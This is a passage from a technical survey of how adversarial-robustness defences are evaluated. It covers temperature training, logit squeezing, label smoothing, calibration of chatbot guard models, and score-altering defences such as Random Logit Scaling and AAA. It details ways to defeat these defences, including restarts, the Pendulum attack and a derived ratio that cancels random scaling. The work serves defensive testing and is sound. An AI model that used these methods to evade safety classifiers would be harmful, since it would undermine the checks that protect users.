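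| Model | Unaltered reviews | BAE | Textfooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, calibrated | 88.56 | 32.40 | 18.79 | 21.36 | 21.11 |
| T = 200, not calibrated | 87.55 | 38.87 | 56.62 | 61.01 | 67.20 |
| T = 200, calibrated | 87.55 | 35.83 | 26.83 | 31.49 | 35.18 |

Without calibration, the method would have seemed to add about 40 points under PWWS. With calibration, it added about 10, which is several times the variation between training runs (3.07 points for the T = 200 model and 1.22 for the baseline).

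Two controls make the gain more convincing. Training the baseline for twice as long raised its accuracy under PWWS only to 22.39%, so longer training does not account for the gain. Training the T = 200 model without rescaling the gradients hardly changed its accuracy under PWWS, although its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 85.12%.

High temperature also helped models that already had some form of adversarial training. Across four such methods, accuracy under PWWS rose by 5 to 7 points. The exception was a model trained on DeepWordBug examples, whose accuracy under DeepWordBug fell from 37.43% to 36.40%.

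The gain depends heavily on the dataset. The next table gives calibrated accuracy under PWWS, including the best result from any training temperature above 1.

| Dataset | Task | T = 1 | Best result above T = 1 | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | film reviews | 21.36 | 31.49 | 200 |
| Emotion | tweets | 11.85 | 16.28 | 200 |
| CoLA | grammatical sentences | 10.23 | 11.98 | 10 |
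| QNLI | questions and answers | 19.79 | 22.54 | 50 |
| MRPC | paraphrases | 28.63 | 32.75 | 10 |
| AGNews | news topics | 43.00 | 42.13 | 1.5 |
| AGNews, 10,000 training articles | news topics | 42.08 | 50.42 | 10 |

Choosing the best of several temperatures overstates the method's benefit, and on QNLI and MRPC the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. On CoLA the gain exceeds that variation but is less than two points. On the tweets, the method brought an improvement but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.72% to 85.67%. On the full AGNews dataset, every higher temperature did worse than T = 1, and accuracy fell to 37.58% at T = 20. A moderate temperature helped again when Raina and colleagues trained on about a tenth of the articles, but they could not explain why.

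Their explanation for the gain is also uncertain. They suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker has to change them more. Their evidence is that a model trained at T = 100 has a wider range of logits. But multiplying a finished model's logits by 100 widens the range just as much without moving any decision boundary. As with GAIRAT's small leads, the gaps between logits matter only relative to how fast the logits can change.

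Raina and colleagues also tested the T = 200 model on adversarial reviews crafted against the baseline, and its accuracy under PWWS was 47.53%. They take this as a sign that transferred attacks cannot undo the gain. This is weak evidence, because transferred attacks also made DDi-AT look far more robust than it proved under a calibrated attack. The 31.49% accuracy under the calibrated attack is better evidence, though it is still an upper bound from one attack at its default settings.

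### Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing

Other methods are meant to make a model more robust by making it less confident. Two of them, published in 2018, add a penalty to the training loss and noise to the training images. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. Clean logit pairing takes two random training images, often from different classes, and penalises the difference between their logits. Both take much less computation than adversarial training because they don't run an attack during training.

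Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retested both in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They ran PGD first with the usual settings and then with larger steps, more iterations and many more random starts. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The strongest attack used 200 steps from each of 10,000 starts on MNIST, and 400 steps from each of 100 starts on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

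| Training method | MNIST, customary PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, customary PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing gave higher accuracy than adversarial training under the usual attack but lower accuracy under the strongest one. Adversarial training also lost some accuracy, but on MNIST it lost 7 points, while logit squeezing lost 66.

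Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the two penalties produced surfaces with many local maxima. PGD climbs to the nearest one and stops, even if a higher one nearby would fool the model. For some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to an adversarial example, which is why restarts mattered so much. With one start, larger steps and more iterations reduced the accuracy of the logit squeezing model only to 39.0%.

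They did not try rescaling the logits, and it might not have exposed the problem. With two classes, the cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin loss does, whatever the scale factor α, so both losses have the same local maxima. With ten classes, changing α changes the weights of the wrong classes and can move the maxima, but it does not reliably remove them. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, also did poorly, leaving logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST.

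A related method, adversarial logit pairing, penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. It resisted attacks better, probably because it trains on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, 3.4 points higher than that of a model trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On MNIST, adding it to full adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that the gains were real.

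### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers confidence by changing the training labels. With K classes and a smoothing factor s, the target for the true class is 1 − s + s/K instead of 1, and the target for every other class is s/K instead of 0. The training loss is lowest when softmax matches these targets, which happens when the true class leads every wrong class by

log( 1 + K(1 − s)/s )

For ten classes, the ideal lead is 4.5 at s = 0.1, a common choice, and only 0.75 at s = 0.9, where the targets are 19% for the true class and 9% for each of the others. Fu, Chen and colleagues measured logits that roughly agree with this in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7 at s = 0.9, and from −5 to 15 without smoothing.

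One experiment compared two WRN-34-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first was smoothed with s = 0.9 and trained without adversarial examples, and the second was adversarially trained. On unaltered images, the smoothed network was right 94.74% of the time and the adversarially trained network 86.83%.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
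| PGD on the cross-entropy, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD on the margin loss, 20 steps | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| Separate margins for different classes, 18 starts | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| APGD on the cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| PGD on the margin loss, 20 calculated starts | 0.15 | 49.13 |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss exposed GAIRAT but made almost no difference here. The margin loss gives PGD the same direction as a cross-entropy attack with a very large α. At α = 1, the smoothed network's logits are so close together that the direction is already nearly as diffuse as it can be. A sweep over α would therefore probably have failed at both ends, and a tester relying on it could have concluded that the network was robust.

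Changing how the attack moved broke the network. APGD used the same cross-entropy loss as the first attack but began with steps of 2ε, twenty times larger. The most successful attack, ODI, first pushes each image in a direction that changes the model's outputs, then starts PGD from there. Fu and colleagues conclude that near the original image, the gradient of a smoothed network often points the wrong way. This agrees with the work on imbalanced gradients in the previous section, where label smoothing was found to be a major cause of the imbalance. Fu and colleagues also report that the smoothed network has no defence against adversarial images crafted on an ordinary network.

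The effect was strong only with heavy smoothing. PGD became less effective when s exceeded about 0.3, so the light smoothing common in ordinary training is less likely to distort a test this much.

Smoothing can also affect tests of adversarially trained models. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a demonstration network that combined adversarial training with label smoothing. The network did better under PGD and kept high accuracy on unaltered images, but part of its apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Mild smoothing can bring a real improvement in robustness, but too much can lower it. A developer who adds smoothing to adversarial training should therefore compare the smoothed and unsmoothed versions under AutoAttack and margin decomposition, not just PGD.

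### Bounded logits

A developer can also limit confidence by passing the logits through a bounded function just before softmax. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, keeps every value between −1 and 1, so with ten classes, softmax confidence cannot exceed about 45%.

Tanh is strictly increasing, so adding it to a trained model preserves the order of the classes and changes no decisions in exact arithmetic. But it can hide the gradient, because its slope is almost zero for large inputs. In float32, its output rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, and an attack that computes its loss after tanh would get no gradient from classes with logits that large. The tester can avoid this by computing the margin from the values before tanh, which rank the classes in the same order.

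*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports, from theory and experiments, that training with tanh does not improve robustness, because the values entering it can still grow large. The paper proposes another bounded function, designed to keep the values small both before and after the function is applied.

Without adversarial training, the new function did about as well as methods that penalise large logits. That is a modest result, since logit squeezing kept only 1.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 retest. With adversarial training, the function matched or exceeded those methods and TRADES. This result is more interesting because TRADES provides real robustness, but a tester should repeat the comparison with many starts and with a margin computed before the bounded function is applied.

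### Calibrated guard models

Guard models are classifiers that check whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They give each reply a score p between 0 and 1 and usually label it safe if p is at least 0.5. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether six guard models kept the same label when a reply was paraphrased. The paraphrases were not adversarial attacks, but the results show how calibration can appear to improve consistency without changing any labels.

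They calibrated each model with a temperature T. For a single score p, this means dividing log(p/(1 − p)) by T and converting the result back to a probability. The logarithm is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Dividing by a positive T doesn't change the sign, so every reply keeps its label. If a reply and its paraphrase had different labels before calibration, they still do afterwards.

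The measurements are consistent with this, since calibration did not change how often paraphrasing flipped a label in any of the six models. For the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, at least one paraphrase flipped the label for 59.38% of the replies labelled unsafe and 1.09% of those labelled safe, both before and after calibration.

Pinneri and Louizos also report flip rates for three ranges of the score, and these rates changed substantially. The table gives the percentages for the same ShieldGemma model.

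| Score of the original reply | Before calibration | After calibration, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 38.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 50.00 | 3.22 |
| 0.75 and above | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Average of the three rates | 29.82 | 1.07 |

All the flips remain. At T = 5, every reply with an original score between about 0.004 and 0.996 moves into the middle range. This adds many replies that the model had scored confidently and whose labels rarely flip, so the flip rate in that range falls. Only the most extreme scores stay in the outer ranges. The average in the last row weights the three ranges equally, regardless of how many replies each contains, so it falls too.

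Pinneri and Louizos explain this in an appendix, but elsewhere they recommend calibration to improve consistency when retraining is impossible. Calibration does not improve consistency for an operator who uses the 0.5 threshold. With another fixed threshold, it can change labels, but only as moving the threshold would. At T = 5, a threshold of 0.75 on the calibrated score is the same as a threshold of about 0.996 on the original one.

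Their main method fine-tunes the guard model to give all paraphrases of a reply nearly the same score, which can change the labels it assigns. On a separate safety benchmark, the accuracy of the larger Llama Guard model rose from 72.49% to 74.54%, which calibration could not have achieved. Confidence also became a better guide to accuracy in four of the six models, although the training did not aim for this.

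The flip rates at the 0.5 threshold are more mixed than the averages over score ranges. Among replies labelled unsafe, the rate fell for all six models, for example from 63.64% to 33.80% for the smaller ShieldGemma. Among replies labelled safe, it rose for five of the six, including the smaller ShieldGemma, where it went from 0.84% to 3.56%. If most replies are safe, the total number of flips may have fallen much less than one would expect from the averages, or even risen.

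## Judging defences that alter the scores an attacker sees

Many classifiers run behind an online service that returns a score for each class but hides the network. A defender can alter these scores without changing the network. If the predicted labels stay the same, all adversarial examples still work, and the defence can only make them harder to find. A tester therefore has to measure how many more queries an attacker needs and how much the altered scores mislead ordinary users.

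### How Square Attack uses the scores

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, needs nothing except scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe it for an ℓ∞ limit as follows:

1. Cover the image with random vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that shift each colour value up or down by ε. Query the model and store the true class's lead over the runner-up.
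2. Pick a square at random and, for each colour channel, set all the values inside it to either ε above or ε below the original.
3. Query the new image. If its lead is smaller than the stored one, keep the change and store the new lead. Otherwise, undo the change.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The attack makes progress only if the comparison in step 3 is reliable, and that comparison is between two separate answers from the service.

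Multiplying the logits by one fixed α hardly affects it. The attacker can take logarithms of the returned probabilities, which gives

log p_y − log p_i = α(z_y − z_i)

Both leads are now α times too large, which leaves their order unchanged unless the service has rounded the probabilities too coarsely.

A new random α for each query breaks the comparison. In this example, the first class is the true one, and the new image is closer to being misclassified:

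| Image | Original logits | Random α | Returned logits | True lead | Lead the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5, 3, 1 | 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| New | 5, 3.5, 1 | 4 | 20, 14, 4 | 1.5 | 6 |

The attacker discards the better image because its lead seems to have tripled. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the two answers have different scales.

An unusually low draw hinders the attack for longer. Suppose the current image has a true lead of 2 and the service draws α = 0.5, so the attack stores a lead of 1. If α can be anything from 0.5 to 10, a new image with a true lead of 1.9 will score below 1 only when α is below 0.53, which happens about 0.3% of the time. Square Attack never queries the stored image again to correct its score, so it can keep rejecting better images for hundreds of queries.

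### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, a July 2026 paper by Dashtbani, Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, proposes this defence. The service multiplies the logits by a random factor α, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000, and returns the result. The developers assume that the attacker knows the method but not the value of α, and can send up to 10,000 queries per image.

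The tests covered three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, mostly on 1,000 images each, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.05. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of six attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Attack | How it searches | No defence | α from 0.5 to 10 | α from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | random squares | 100 | 59.85 | 43.05 |
| SignHunter | flips the signs of groups of changes | 100 | 18.83 | 17.85 |
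| Bandit | estimates the gradient, reusing earlier estimates | 100 | 25.73 | 1.56 |
| NES | estimates the gradient from 30 samples per step | 99.48 | 79.36 | 73.03 |
| ZO-signSGD | estimates gradient signs from 30 samples per step | 94.56 | 64.22 | 65.36 |
| BruSLe | changes at most 10 pixels | 99.07 | 83.09 | 54.05 |

The defence nearly stopped Bandit, but NES still succeeded on about three quarters of the images. NES combines many samples at each step, which may average out part of the random scale.

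Square Attack succeeded on every image when the networks had no defence. The next table compares its success rates on all four networks. It includes the best result among the three rival defences that add random noise to the input, the logits or the network's internal features.

| Network | Best noise defence | α from 0.5 to 10 | α from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.19 | 59.85 | 43.05 |
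| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 54.35 | 34.42 | 21.56 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 68.98 | 58.74 | 41.38 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.45 | 59.55 | 48.52 |

The exact figures are uncertain. When the developers attacked ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Square Attack succeeded on 69.3% with the narrow range and 53.0% with the wide range. Both rates were about ten points higher than on the sample of 1,000, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

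The successful attacks were also very short, averaging 14 queries on ImageNet with the wide range. About half of the images were therefore misclassified almost at once, probably because of the starting stripes or the first few squares, before the attack had compared many scores. A defence that keeps the labels unchanged cannot prevent this. At twice the perturbation limit, Square Attack succeeded on 85.48% of the ResNet-18 images despite the wide range.

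In a separate test with the wide range, the success rate was 44.5% after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries. The developers interpret such small increases as evidence of robustness rather than delay. But the rate would also stay flat if the attack were stuck on a lucky draw, since extra queries would then be as uninformative as extra PGD steps on a zero gradient.

### What averaging recovers

An attacker can send each image several times and average the answers. The developers tried this with Square Attack on ResNet-18, and the table gives the success rates in per cent. The runs with 25 or more repeats used 1,000 images and the others used 2,000, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

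| Queries per image at each step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0.5 to 10 | 40.48 | 50.50 | 55.48 | 62.45 | 72.20 | 74.07 |
| α from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34 | 41.22 | 42.53 | 75.73 | 70.13 | 73.24 |

With 100 repeats, the attack succeeded on nearly three quarters of the images. Successful attacks took about 2,000 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network in the main experiment. The defence still did better than the noise defences, against which the same attack succeeded on about 84% of images.

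*Random Logit Scaling* attributes the wide range's better results at five and ten repeats to the extra queries an attacker needs to average out the random scaling. This explanation should hardly apply to an attacker who averages the returned logits. The standard deviation of α is 52% of its mean for the narrow range and 58% for the wide one, so both need about the same number of repeats. Averaging probabilities is harder with the wide range because nearly all the probabilities round to 0 or 1.

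### Cancelling the scale within one answer

Every logit in a single answer has the same random scale α, so an attacker may be able to remove α without repeating a query to average it out as noise. The following derivation is original and does not appear in *Random Logit Scaling*.

Take the true class y and two wrong classes a and b. Each difference between log-probabilities contains α once, and dividing one difference by the other removes it:

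(log p_y − log p_a) / (log p_y − log p_b) = α(z_y − z_a) / α(z_y − z_b) = (z_y − z_a) / (z_y − z_b)

If a is the runner-up and b the third-ranked class, this ratio is the DLR loss without its minus sign, so it falls to 0 exactly when the runner-up's logit equals the true class's.

In the two-query example, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 for the current image and 6/16 = 0.375 for the new one. The attacker now keeps the right image after one query. The lucky draws disappear too, because the stored value no longer depends on α.

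Unlike the lead, the ratio also falls when the third class drops further behind, even if the runner-up has come no closer. An attacker could reduce this problem by dividing the lead by the spread of all the logits instead. A single class affects the spread less, and dividing by it cancels α equally well.

The ratio needs at least three classes, as the DLR loss does, so with two the attacker has to go back to averaging. It also needs the service to return precise enough scores. If the service returns scaled logits, as the developers assume, every answer is usable. If it returns float32 probabilities, the probability of any class whose scaled logit is more than about 103 below the top one rounds to zero. For an image whose third class is 10 below the top before scaling, the narrow range never makes the gap that large, but the wide range does in about 99% of answers, so the attacker would need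 roughly 100 queries for each usable answer.

*Random Logit Scaling* did not test an attacker who uses such a ratio, and neither did *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), which later retested the defence. Algebraically, α cancels, but this does not establish how often the attack would succeed. A tester can measure that by running Square Attack with this ratio on the undefended model, because the ratio is the same with and without the random scale, apart from rounding.

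The effort such an attack takes is easy to overlook because it requires no extra queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) makes this point about defences that alter a model's outputs to stop others from training a copy on them. It allows the attacker any calculation on the collected outputs without counting it against them. In its tests, deleting repetitions from the outputs restored much of the accuracy that the defence was meant to take from the copy.

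### AAA and the attacker who changes direction

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, or AAA (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), is an earlier defence that misleads the attacker without randomness. It divides the possible leads into intervals, by default 6 units long. Within each interval, the linear version's reported lead rises as the true lead falls. In the sine version, it rises through the middle of the interval and falls near both ends.

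| True lead | Reported lead, linear version | Reported lead, sine version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

Under the sine version, an attacker who reaches a true lead of 4.5 sees a lead of 0.3 and seems close to succeeding. Each small step towards the boundary then raises the reported lead, so the attacker undoes it. The reported lead stays positive as long as the true lead does, so the label doesn't change. The defence briefly optimizes the logits to match this curve and to bring the confidence closer to a calibrated value.

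At the 8/255 limit, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced a CIFAR-10 WRN-28's accuracy to 0.09% without a defence, 67.44% with adversarial training and 80.59% with the linear version of AAA. But an attacker can exploit the linear version by keeping changes that raise the reported lead, which reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31% in a 100-query test. The sine version's accuracy fell only from 78.34% to 76.41%, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it resists adaptive attackers.

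A hundred queries were too few to test that conclusion. *Random Logit Scaling* introduces the Pendulum attack, which starts by lowering the reported lead. After a set number of steps without progress, it switches to raising the lead, and after another series of failures it switches back. This lets the attacker escape the false minima and continue towards the real boundary.

| Attack on the sine version of AAA | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
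|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, switches after 5 failures | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, switches after 10 failures | 81.42% | 2,946 |

Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image against the same ResNet-18. AAA therefore lowered the success rate by about 54 percentage points, and Pendulum recovered almost 36 of them, or two thirds, but used about 25 times as many queries.

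Fu, Guo and Luo had already published nearly the same tactic in February, in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). It lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% on an ImageNet network protected by the sine version of AAA. Their own defence switches the reported lead between a rising and a falling curve at every small change in the true lead, so an attacker can't rely on either direction for long. Under the most damaging of the four tactics they tried, it kept 60.9% accuracy on a WideResNet-50, compared with 36.8% for the sine version.

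Fu and colleagues considered choosing between the two curves at random but rejected the idea because an attacker could tell them apart with only about five queries per image. The fixed version may have another weakness. It changes only the top class's score, so the attacker still sees the true scores of all the wrong classes. An attacker could ignore the top score and try to raise the runner-up's, as in the first stage of the margin decomposition attack described earlier. Fu and colleagues did not test this.

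Javeri and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *Random Logit Scaling*, proposed another fixed defence in October 2026. It returns probabilities that lead an attacker away from the real boundary. They tested it and the two older defences on an ImageNet vision transformer against two attacks, one using tenfold averaging and the other using Pendulum. The better of the two attacks succeeded on 40.53% of images with AAA, 36.19% with random scaling and 30.12% with the new defence. However, they allowed only 1,000 queries per image, so an attacker who averages ten answers gets only 100 steps. All three success rates could rise with a larger query budget.

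### Attackers who need no scores

A label-only attack makes all of these defences irrelevant. It usually starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Each answer reveals only which side of the boundary an image is on. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that this is difficult because the label normally changes only near the boundary, so the attack has to search that narrow region.

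The first label-only attacks moved along the decision boundary at random. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), later ones became more efficient by estimating the boundary's direction or by searching directly for a better direction from which to approach it. Chen and colleagues say that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for attacks that use scores, and consider them too inefficient to be a serious threat. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) instead calls label-only access the most practical setting, because it assumes the least about what an attacker can see.

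Attackers can always ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels, so altering the scores cannot force them to make more queries than the best label-only attack needs. Averaging and Pendulum already take 2,000 to 3,000 queries, which is in the same range as label-only attacks. To measure how much the defence still helps, a tester should run both kinds of attack on the same model with the same number of queries. Chen and colleagues compare the two kinds in an appendix, but the three 2026 papers on these defences tested only attacks that use scores.

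White-box attackers have full access to the original logits and can bypass the altered scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve robustness in this setting, and that it would misleadingly raise a model's AutoAttack score. AAA also does not improve robustness to adversarial images crafted on another network, because the defended model gives them the same labels as the undefended one. A tester measuring robust accuracy should therefore attack the original logits, and separately report any increase in the number of queries an attack needs.

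### The cost to users

Forcing an attacker to make more queries has some value, because it can make the attack too expensive and gives a service that watches for thousands of similar images more time to notice it. But ordinary users also receive the altered scores.

Suppose a clinic sends every image with less than 90% confidence to a doctor. A two-class model gives one image a lead of 1, which means 73% confidence, so the doctor should see it. With α drawn from 0.5 to 10, the service reports more than 90% confidence for this image in about 82% of its answers, and in those cases the image skips the review. With the wide range, the share rises to 99.8%. Sending the same image twice can also produce different decisions about whether to review it.

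On CIFAR-10, random scaling with the wide range removed nearly all the information from the scores, although its average effect looks small. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.68% to 4.01% with the narrow range and 4.48% with the wide one. ResNet-18 gets 4.47% of these images wrong, so 4.48% is almost exactly the calibration error it would have if it always reported 100% confidence.

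Random scaling changes the scores more for models that are less certain to begin with. On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues added up the differences between the original and returned probabilities for each image, a total that can be at most 2. The total averaged 0.33 and reached 1.74 with the narrow range, while noise added to the input averaged 0.11. On CIFAR-10, the developers had used a slightly different measure and found that random scaling distorted the scores less than input noise did.

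AAA does less harm on average. It reduced the calibration error of the CIFAR-10 WRN-28 from 3.52% to 2.46%. But individual answers can still be far off, which matters to a user who has to make a decision about one image. On ImageNet, the total change averaged 0.28 and reached 1.60.

*Random Logit Scaling* recommends the defence mainly where the predicted label matters more than accurate confidence. An operator in that position could instead return only the label, which would deny score-based attackers the scores they rely on and avoid giving users false ones. When users do need confidence values, random scaling makes those values less accurate. The case for altering scores is therefore strongest for a service that must return a score but whose users rarely act on its exact value.
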